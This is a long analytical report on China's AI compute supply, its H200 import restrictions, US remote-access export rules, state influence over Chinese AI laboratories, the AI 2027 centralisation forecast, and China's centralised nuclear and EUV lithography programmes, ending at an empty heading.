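Renting computing capacity abroad was simpler and legal. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China, which it denies. Chinese AI companies rushed to reserve capacity abroad in early November because they expected Washington to stop them from renting it.

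The Commerce Department did so on 16 November with a rule that requires exporters to get a licence to supply data centres anywhere that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H200s. Chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence unless the recipient is an American company.

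Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions" (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos. It covers middlemen who train "super intelligence" models for restricted companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

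### How far 600,000 chips would go

Each H200 that Beijing was keeping at the border can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training. The American threshold implies nearly the same speed. US regulators score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. If 750 H200s reach 12 million points, each scores 16,000, which at 16 bits means 10¹⁵ operations per second.

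In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the theoretical speed is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then:

600,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The table compares smaller numbers of chips under the same assumptions.

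| H200 chips | What the number stands for | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | What Beijing let one large company import | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 per cent |
| 100,000 | One company's maximum American allowance | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 60 per cent |
| 200,000 | Upper limit of the approvals reported in July | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 times |
| 600,000 | The reported Hong Kong stockpile | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 times |

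A company with only its 10,000 imported H200s would need about four years to match Grok 4's training run. The whole stockpile could do it in less than a month. By late 2026 Grok 4 was an old model, so matching it would not put a Chinese laboratory at the frontier. But Chinese developers have built strong models with much less compute than their American rivals used.

The calculation assumes that someone could use all the chips together. With their servers and cooling, 600,000 H200s would use nearly a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Connecting them would require a huge amount of networking equipment, and in a cluster that size some chip is always failing, so 40 per cent may be too high.

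The chips would also have to come under one owner. Washington licensed them to particular companies, including 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Beijing could requisition chips in Hong Kong. That would have risked an American cut-off while Nvidia was still shipping, but the risk matters less now that Nvidia has stopped.

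I would treat the figure of 600,000 as a high estimate, because it fits badly with Nvidia's accounts.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, or only $4,000 for each chip in the stockpile. An H200 costs far more. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those sales would cover 96,000 chips. Earlier quarters can't account for many of the remaining chips, since a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that very few had shipped (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). Middlemen may have brought in chips that Nvidia had booked as sales elsewhere, or the two sources may have been wrong. A stockpile of 96,000 chips would be too small to complete one Grok 4 training run in 90 days.

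### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. American officials estimated in 2025 that it could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. James cites an unconfirmed leak that puts its capacity for 2026 at about 750,000. If both numbers are right, capacity almost quadrupled in a year, but neither is a production count.

Even the older chips were partly foreign. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that Huawei's flagship 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea. By his account, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before Washington intervened. He doubts that China can make the 910C at scale on its own. Moolenaar wants tight export controls, so he has reason to stress Huawei's weakness, and Huang has the opposite incentive.

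The Korean part is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without it, a fast processor is idle most of the time. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's supply, and the US government restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei's output therefore depends on how many processors it can make, how much foreign memory it has left, and how fast Chinese manufacturers can replace that memory. Huawei doesn't publish its processor capacity or how much foreign memory it has left.

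Software also makes it harder to switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips. About a dozen Chinese companies design AI chips, and their programming tools are mostly incompatible with one another, so a developer who leaves Nvidia has to rewrite code for one company's chips and may have to rewrite it again for another's.

The best-known estimate of China's share of world compute is an old one, from an Epoch study of June 2025. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited the study, which ranked the United States first and China second, in a letter opposing H200 sales. Epoch estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI clusters it knew of and China about 15 per cent, but those clusters were only a minority of the world's total. It also counted clusters by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as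 Chinese.

### Did Beijing think it had time?

A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have had a strong reason to take every H200 on offer, because China's own chips would probably not catch up in time. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told Feng that Chinese chips were unlikely to close the country's computing gap soon. Dario Amodei, who heads the American laboratory Anthropic and opposes the sales, expects China to need "many years" to build its own chip industry.

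The refusal therefore suggests that the people who made it do not expect superintelligence soon, but others might decide whether to start a secret programme. The planning commission, which ruled on the imports, also runs AI Plus and has an economic planner's concerns.

Refusing the chips also did less harm to Chinese companies than it appears. They could still train models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, and Beijing was content for them to keep H200s outside the mainland. The import limits slowed Chinese laboratories without cutting them off from Nvidia.

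The decision also doesn't fit neatly with the view that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. Millions of people using AI agents need a lot of inference, which H200s would have helped to supply. Yet officials made an exception for training and told companies to run their models on Chinese chips. If they had cared only about adoption, they would have had little reason to exempt training. They evidently cared about developing frontier models too, though not enough to let H200s in freely.

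### Independence before speed

A wish to stop depending on American chips best explains the details of the policy. Officials considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips, asked buyers to justify choosing Nvidia, and reserved inference for Chinese suppliers. These measures would bring customers and income to Huawei and its Chinese competitors, and more programmers would learn to use their software.

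Washington had also shown the risk of dependence by blocking the H20 in April 2025 and allowing it again in July. Some Americans openly hope to exploit that dependence. In an interview quoted by The Korea Times, Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's. The company wants to "hook" China, he said, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". Amodei thinks this cannot work because Beijing is determined to build its own chip industry anyway. He thinks sales would only help China in the meantime. Beijing's conduct supports his view of its determination, but the sales could not help China much while Beijing kept most of the chips out.

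Chinese officials have security reasons as well. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments, and Nvidia has developed software that can reveal which country a chip is in. A suspicious buyer could see the American testing requirement as another opportunity for Washington to tamper with H200s.

The industrial argument for refusing H200s depends on software, because if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, imports take no sales from it. Engineers who can get H200s will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, so Chinese chips will still be hard to use when there are finally enough of them. Beijing seems to have accepted a shortage of computing power now to avoid that outcome, which makes sense only if it expects the competition to last for many years.

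A state planning a secret superintelligence programme would also want independence, so that Washington could not track or cut off its chips. But such a state would save its best domestic chips for the programme, and Beijing was steering them towards everyday commercial use. Beijing also split the few H200s it admitted among competing companies, in lots of about 10,000, whereas a centralised programme would need pooled compute. Its power to approve each purchase would still let it favour a single laboratory later.

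### Was Beijing bargaining?

Beijing may have held back purchases to get something better from Washington, such as Blackwell chips or looser controls on chipmaking equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the equipment controls were crucial to America's lead, so China would gain a lot from weakening them. The H200 licences had followed trade negotiations between the two governments. A stockpile in Hong Kong would fit this bargaining strategy, since Beijing could release the chips within days of a deal.

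However, the people who spoke to Reuters described a worry about dependence and mentioned no demand that Washington could meet. Bargaining also doesn't explain why officials wanted Chinese chips for inference. It may have affected the timing of approvals but is a poor explanation for the policy as a whole.

Nvidia's halt and the new American rule make Beijing's motives easier to test. While Nvidia refuses to ship H200s, Beijing can't use future orders as leverage, and Chinese companies may lose much of their rented capacity after the 90-day deadline on 17 February 2027. If Beijing then admits the Hong Kong chips, it was probably bargaining, or it cares more about frontier AI than its conduct in 2026 suggests. If it still keeps them out when its companies have few other places to train, the case that it puts independence ahead of speed will be much stronger.

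## How the state treats China's leading AI laboratories

The companies that needed Beijing's permission to import H200s also build China's best AI models. Private founders or shareholders control the five leaders, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and ByteDance. The state holds stakes in some of them, decides what their chatbots may say and can block their sale to foreign buyers. To run a centralised programme, it would need much more authority over their chips and researchers.

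### Five rivals and more on the way

Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is still private and has large foreign shareholders. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and is listed in Hong Kong. Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, and DeepSeek are both preparing to list their shares. For years, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng funded it through his investment firm.

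China's leading AI laboratories compete hard, especially on price. After DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September 2026, shares in two rivals, Z.AI and MiniMax, fell. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* mentions a "DeepSeek death zone", where a company can neither beat DeepSeek's performance nor undercut its prices.

New competitors are still entering the field. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October that three well-known companies from other parts of the tech industry had started building their own large language models. It compared this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same in America.

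### How far behind they are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of model capability. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair guide to how far China trails, but it leaves out closed Chinese models.

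The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reports that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best American models of February. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as an American model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

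AISI and its American counterpart then tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, and the results look much worse for China. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

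These findings are compatible because a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. A Chinese model with a four-month lag matches an American one from four months earlier, and American models had improved sharply in between. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded.

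Moonshot may also owe some of its progress to American models. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the company of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers. The Decoder suggests this could explain the uneven scores, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, leaving few answers of that kind to copy. The accusation is unproven and comes from a government that wants to slow Moonshot down. If it is true, the lag partly reflects how quickly Chinese developers can copy, and they would find it harder to overtake the models they learn from.

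Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). I put more weight on estimates of how many months China is behind, because models with similar test scores can differ greatly on difficult work. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown China behind over the past year. She thinks people who see China catching up often mistake its ambitions for achievements.

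### What the companies say they want

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. In it, AI first learns from people, then uses tools and writes software to act on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses humans. Wu had a commercial reason to describe the future this way, since Alibaba sells the computing power that such systems would need. But the company had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

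Z.AI's founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a letter in July 2026 that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales under a plan called "Touch High". "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance".

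Self-training is the most important of these for a race. If AI systems could do the research that produces more capable AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement, progress might speed up a lot and a small lead might grow. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that Z.AI intends to spend two years on the plan, invest in systems that can improve themselves and, as part of its safety work, spend billions of dollars studying how models reach their decisions. That would be a huge sum for a company of Z.AI's size, and a letter to employees doesn't commit it to spending the money.

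In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a discussion among heads of Chinese laboratories, Tang asked the government to keep improving the business environment. Yao Shunyu of Tencent named three obstacles: chips and the machines that make them, business customers who are reluctant to pay, and a shortage of people willing to bet on entirely new ideas. Neither man described a state programme. Merging the laboratories would not produce more chips, and it might make the third problem worse.

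### The institutes that the state does run

State-backed scientists have mostly looked for other routes to AGI. The main example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, used to work at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to CSET, the institute has recruited about 30 leading scientists who studied at American and British research universities, several of whom trained under US government programmes.

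BIGAI chose not to build very large language models. Zhu wants "small data, big task" systems that would learn many kinds of activity from a few examples, as people do. In his view, language models use huge amounts of data to learn narrow skills. He compares China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

Zhu told senior state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme for nuclear weapons, missiles and space. This is the clearest case of a Chinese scientist asking the state to treat AGI as a national mission. But he was promoting his own institute, and nothing suggests that the leadership gave him powers comparable to those of the Mao-era programme. His institute also avoids very large models, so it has much less use for hundreds of thousands of chips.

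His doubts are common among senior Chinese scientists. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes about a dozen of them, including heads of institutes at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most want to add something to language models, such as a body or a design closer to the brain. They include Tang Jie, who argued that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". Eighteen months later, robotics was not among his four priorities for Z.AI, so such statements are a poor guide to what a laboratory will do next.

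Embodied AI, meaning systems that learn by acting through robots or in simulations, has become the most popular alternative with officials. In February 2025 the city of Beijing announced a plan for more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. Around ten provinces and cities included robots or embodied AI in their work reports that year. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *China's Embodied AI* that China is pursuing AGI and economic benefits at the same time. Factory robots would be worth the money even if they never led to AGI, so this spending fits the diffusion reading equally well.

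Who advises the leadership also matters. If senior state scientists tell officials that language models are a dead end, officials have less reason to take over the companies that build them. An American breakthrough with a language model would undermine that advice.

### Money and computing power

The state reportedly has rights in DeepSeek that other investors did not get in the company's first outside funding round, which raised over $7.4 billion. The others had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought its shares directly, and it can vote them and sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Reuters reported these terms but could not independently verify them.

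Liang reportedly supplied about 40 per cent of the money himself and kept control. The state has gained a say in the company and probably a good knowledge of its plans, which would be useful if it ever wanted to turn DeepSeek into a national champion. But the state negotiated for votes, which it would not have needed to do if it already commanded the company.

DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more in the autumn of 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that the investment partnership for that round included two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, along with Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several venture capital firms. The round was nearly twice the size of the $8.2 billion national AI fund.

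Local governments help with computing power. One gives companies in a technology park outside Beijing free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times report relayed by Enikos, a Greek news site. This is valuable to a start-up but small for a company developing frontier models. At the $25,000 a chip assumed earlier, $50 million buys 2,000 H200s. RAND judges that the state has allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently and credits private firms with most of the industry's growth.

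Xi visited the park in February 2026 and told his hosts to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. He was using the language of the whole-nation system, but the park houses hundreds of companies.

### Rules and informal pressure

Chinese regulators require registration and testing, and they require chatbots' answers to respect the Communist Party's positions. Officials have less control over research than over sales, because the main rules, from 2023, do not cover models that a developer does not release to the public. A laboratory could train a far more capable model for internal use without registering it under those rules.

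Officials can also tell companies what they want. After Anthropic released Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to the Journal. Z.AI said in August that it had matched Mythos. AISI's figures for GLM-5.2 predate that announcement, so they can't show whether the claim is true.

This is some of the best evidence that China is racing the United States, because Beijing reacted to an American advance at the frontier by asking for the same capability. It does not show a centralised response, since officials turned to several companies that continued to compete. Beijing also asked for one capability with obvious uses in defence and espionage, which a government could want without wanting superintelligence.

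### Keeping people and companies in China

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports. Officials apparently feared that people like these might reveal secrets, accept jobs abroad or face arrest. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many researchers the restrictions affect.

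Beijing also guards companies. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore before agreeing to sell itself to Meta. On 27 April 2026, China blocked the deal and ordered the parties to undo it, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Other founders have probably noticed that moving abroad did not put Manus out of Beijing's reach.

Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that Manus had raised $500 million by October. Beijing had stopped an American company from getting Manus's engineers but did not move them into a state laboratory. Like the travel limits, Beijing's intervention kept talent in the country. Under a centralised programme, the state would also tell researchers where to work.

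### The Party inside the companies

The Party's constitution calls for a branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, and all large technology companies have one. Members hold meetings, pass on political messages and can report problems to officials. There is little public evidence that they choose research projects.

The state has also bought small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The state uses such holdings, often called "golden shares", mostly to control news and video. But if Beijing decided to direct AI research, officials could readily use them to pass on orders, and the public might not notice.

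Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism", which fits the state's relationships with the leading AI laboratories well. Many companies pursue their own plans, but the state can intervene where it chooses. The term doesn't specify how far state control might go in an emergency.

### State money and American money

State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to the Times report. That averages less than $8 billion a year. Caixin Global puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025.

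The comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the Chinese money probably came late in the period, and the total leaves out the hundreds of billions of dollars that the government and state banks pledged in 2025. It also leaves out what companies spend from their own profits. Alibaba's three-year plan alone is more than six times the size of the national AI fund.

Still, Chinese laboratories have less money. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised over $100 billion, several times DeepSeek's total. Ekonomim's *Nvidia ambargosuna Huawei yanıtı* estimates that OpenAI's planned $500 billion Stargate project is about five times what China invested in AI data centres over the past five years. That would put Chinese investment at roughly $100 billion, though the Stargate figure is planned rather than actual spending.

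Beijing could close much of this gap, since it has directed larger sums to railways and housing. More spending would not solve the chip shortage as easily. Taking over the laboratories would let Beijing move existing chips to one team, leaving fewer for the other teams and their customers, but would not increase the total supply.

### Scoring the arrangement

| Criterion | Evidence in late 2026 | Met? |
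|---|---|---|
| A named goal | Alibaba and Z.AI name superintelligence or AGI as their aim; the Party leadership has not committed the country to building superintelligence | No |
| One command | Several agencies regulate, fund and press the companies; founders still run them | No |
| Pooled compute | Companies buy and rent their own chips; Beijing approves imports and offers some shared capacity | No, but Beijing could redirect imports |
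| Pooled staff | Researchers work for rival companies; limits on travel and foreign takeovers keep them in China | No |
| No rivals | At least five strong developers, with more joining | Clearly no |

A secret order could make the first two answers wrong, but the last three are more reliable as long as rival companies keep publicly releasing models and raising money.

The state does pool some resources. In October 2026 it launched China National Data Group, a central state-owned company that will gather data from different regions and industries, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. The company will build a national data market and share data across sectors. It does not train models, and a market with many buyers suits competing laboratories better than it would suit a single programme.

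### Checking a forecast of centralisation

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted roughly the opposite of this arrangement. In it, China centralises its AI research in mid-2026. The forecasters called themselves "highly uncertain" overall but considered their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded than what follows", so this prediction is fair to check.

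In the scenario, China is short of chips and has fallen behind. Party hawks warn the leader that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he decides to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually join a group led by "DeepCent", a fictional company that represents China's strongest laboratory. The government builds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a huge data centre with secure housing, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

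| What the scenario says of mid-2026 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's best laboratories are "about six months behind" | About right, by both Epoch's and AISI's estimates |
| The leader "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research" | No public sign; private investors were putting billions into DeepSeek |
| AI companies get "an immediate information-sharing mechanism" | None known; many companies publish their models by choice |
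| "Almost 50% of China's AI-relevant compute" works for one group | No sign; several companies run large clusters |
| "over 80% of new chips are directed to the CDZ" | No sign; chips go to many buyers |
| A "mega-datacenter" stands at Tianwan | None known |
| "all the best researchers merge into a DeepCent-led collective" | Not due until about mid-2027; no sign so far |

The forecasters were right about China's position but, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about how its leaders would respond. The predicted merger should be given more time than the other predictions because it was to happen "over the course of a year". No forced merger of leading laboratories, or training run that combines their chips, is publicly known.

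The closest real equivalent to the fictional site is a data centre of about one gigawatt that DeepSeek plans in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Live Trading News' *China's Coordinated Push in AI, Quantum Computing and Blockchain* reports third-hand, from a Bloomberg story, that it will hold at least 160,000 Huawei chips. DeepSeek would own it and use it to run models for customers, so it would be a company project despite its size.

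We can compare those chips with the scenario's percentages. Official figures put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, where one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each Huawei chip were as fast as an H200, which is generous, the site would provide:

160,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 160 EFLOPS

That is 7 per cent of the national total, compared with almost 50 per cent in the scenario. Even if the whole order arrived in one year, it would take about a fifth of the 750,000 chips that Huawei could reportedly make in 2026. The official total may overstate the capacity of older and weaker equipment, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

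A site as large as the one in the AI 2027 scenario, which has "millions of GPUs" (graphics chips of the kind that Nvidia makes), would be hard to hide. Two million of Nvidia's H200 chips would need more than three gigawatts of power, and taking that many would leave Chinese cloud companies with very little computing capacity to sell.

A smaller secret project remains possible, but events in 2026 count against the scenario's explanation for why China would centralise. The main conditions it described were present, since Chinese laboratories were months behind and short of chips, and Mythos had alarmed the government. Beijing responded by pushing competing companies to catch up, while continuing to limit their supply of Nvidia chips.

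## Two programmes Beijing did centralise: nuclear weapons and chipmaking machines

In 2026 Beijing left its AI laboratories to compete, but it has centralised work on other technologies. Under Mao, the state built nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite, a programme the government has called "Two Bombs, One Satellite" since 1999. Since about 2019 it has run a secret effort to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. In both cases China wanted something that foreigners had already built and eventually refused to supply.

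### Why Mao wanted the bomb

Mao called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger", but in January 1955 he told the Politburo that China would build one. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* attributes the decision largely to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when American nuclear threats convinced Mao that China could not protect itself without the bomb. In April 1956 he told the Politburo that China had to have it "if we don't want to be bullied", according to the National Security Archive.

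China first sought help from the Soviet Union. In a study for the Wilson Center, Shen Zhihua and Yafeng Xia describe Soviet aid that included a research reactor, joint uranium mining and training for scientists. The aid was officially for peaceful purposes, but Mao meant from the outset to use it as the basis for a weapons programme. In 1957, after Mao had backed Nikita Khrushchev in a Kremlin power struggle, Moscow promised China a short-range missile and a prototype atomic bomb, and the next year a Soviet delegation came to Beijing to explain how to make a nuclear weapon, according to the Nuclear Museum.

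In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not send the prototype after all. Many of the programme's main plants were then at the peak of construction (Zhang 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). The Chinese code-named their first bomb "596", after the year and month of the letter.

The refusal came too late to stop the programme, because China already had trained scientists and half-built plants. The main English-language history is *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book found that Soviet help was critical at the start but that the Chinese did most of the work without it.

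### Zhou Enlai's commission

The leadership had put the bomb ahead of almost everything else even before the break with Moscow. In guidelines of July 1958, quoted in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, it called for concentrating people, materials and money on nuclear weapons, and wrote that "any other projects for our country's reconstruction will have to take second place." China was poor and about to suffer one of the worst famines in history.

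Authority was still divided between the ministry that ran the nuclear industry and a defence science commission under Marshal Nie Rongzhen, which oversaw both that ministry and the missile builders. In November 1962 the leadership set up the Central Special Commission above them to speed up the first test. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. With so many ministers as members, the commission could presumably settle most disputes over factories and staff immediately. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, less than two years after the commission was set up.

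The hydrogen bomb shows how quickly this system could act. A few weeks after the first atomic test, Zhou asked the nuclear minister, Liu Jie, when a hydrogen bomb would be ready. Liu estimated three to five years. Zhou told him five was too many, and Mao thought even three was too slow. On 3 February 1965 the ministry set a goal of testing one in 1968, and Zhou's commission approved it the next day. Liu said that meeting this date would make China the fastest nuclear power to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. China tested its first hydrogen device in December 1966 and a full-scale bomb in June 1967.

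From 1960 the ministry also kept a small group of hydrogen bomb theorists at a separate institute so as not to distract the atomic bomb designers. The group grew to nearly 40 people, and in January 1965 the ministry merged it with the main weapons institute. A centralised programme can therefore have more than one team as long as somebody can order the teams to merge, but no one is known to have that power over DeepSeek and Alibaba.

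Only eight people were to know when the first atomic test would take place, according to ThePrint. Zhou invented code words for it, calling the bomb "Miss Qiu", the tower her "dressing table" and the detonator her "braid". American intelligence analysts knew about the plant in Lanzhou that enriched the uranium but did not believe it had been running long enough to supply a bomb. Foreign analysts could similarly find a huge Chinese data centre and still misjudge what its operators had achieved.

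The programme's cost is harder to establish. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, Barnett (1966) had to estimate it for the US Army War College from the likely cost of building and running the plants. The order to put other projects second is better evidence of how much the leadership was willing to give up.

The nuclear weapons programme influenced later Chinese science policy. Feigenbaum (2003), in *China's Techno-Warriors*, argues that a military approach to national development became embedded under Communist rule. In 1987 Qian Xuesen, who had led the missile programme, was still telling colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare". Officials who use such language about AI today may be following this tradition without planning another programme like the one that built the bomb.

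### What it helped to know

Chinese weapons scientists knew that hydrogen bombs were possible because the United States and the Soviet Union had already tested them, but they knew very little about how one worked. They spent about a year on a Soviet design called the "layer cake", which turned out to be a dead end.

They then searched foreign publications for clues. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library. They found only one useful sentence, which mentioned a "brilliant idea" by the American physicist Edward Teller but did not explain it. A deputy director of the theory division learned more from magazine photographs of nuclear missiles. The missiles were long cylinders, whereas a layer-cake bomb would be a large sphere, so he concluded that hydrogen bombs must work on a different principle.

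China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) concludes that material constraints and imitation have shaped China's nuclear forces throughout their history. IGCC and MERICS similarly find that the whole-nation system works best when there is something to emulate. But China built a hydrogen bomb with little more to go on than the knowledge that others had done it.

The satellite took longer. In 1958 the Chinese Academy of Sciences planned to launch one before October 1959, but China knew too little about rocketry. The official in charge postponed the project in January 1959 so that engineers could work on more basic technology first. Work resumed in 1965, and China launched its first satellite in 1970. The leadership had wanted a satellite all along but was willing to wait until the country could build the rocket.

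### A machine that only one company makes

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a shorter wavelength and cost around $250 million each. Inside them, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a hot plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus it.

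ASML built a prototype EUV machine in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019. The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the company has never sold one there.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that China had finished building its own prototype EUV chipmaking machine in early 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

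The government runs the project as part of a national chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission. Goodrich had assumed that the commission worked on semiconductors in private, and the Reuters report supports that assumption. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers on the project, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress.

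Much of the expertise came from ASML. In 2019 China began offering chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. Recruiters especially sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases.

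Other staff take machines apart. About 100 recent graduates try to copy components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk. Anyone who reassembles a part gets a bonus. The project obtains parts from old ASML equipment and second-hand markets, sometimes through middlemen who hide the real buyer. At Huawei, members of the chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and the company keeps the teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing.

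Most of these details come from a few unnamed people, although Reuters also checked government documents and patent filings. Part of the story gained a named source in October 2026, when Huawei's consumer chief Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He did not say when they would be ready.

Thousands of engineers worked on these machines for about six years before Reuters reported the prototype, so a large Chinese project can evidently stay secret for longer than many outsiders would expect. An AI programme would be harder to hide, because customers would notice if DeepSeek's researchers and chips disappeared, whereas China had no EUV industry that the public would miss.

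### How close the machine is

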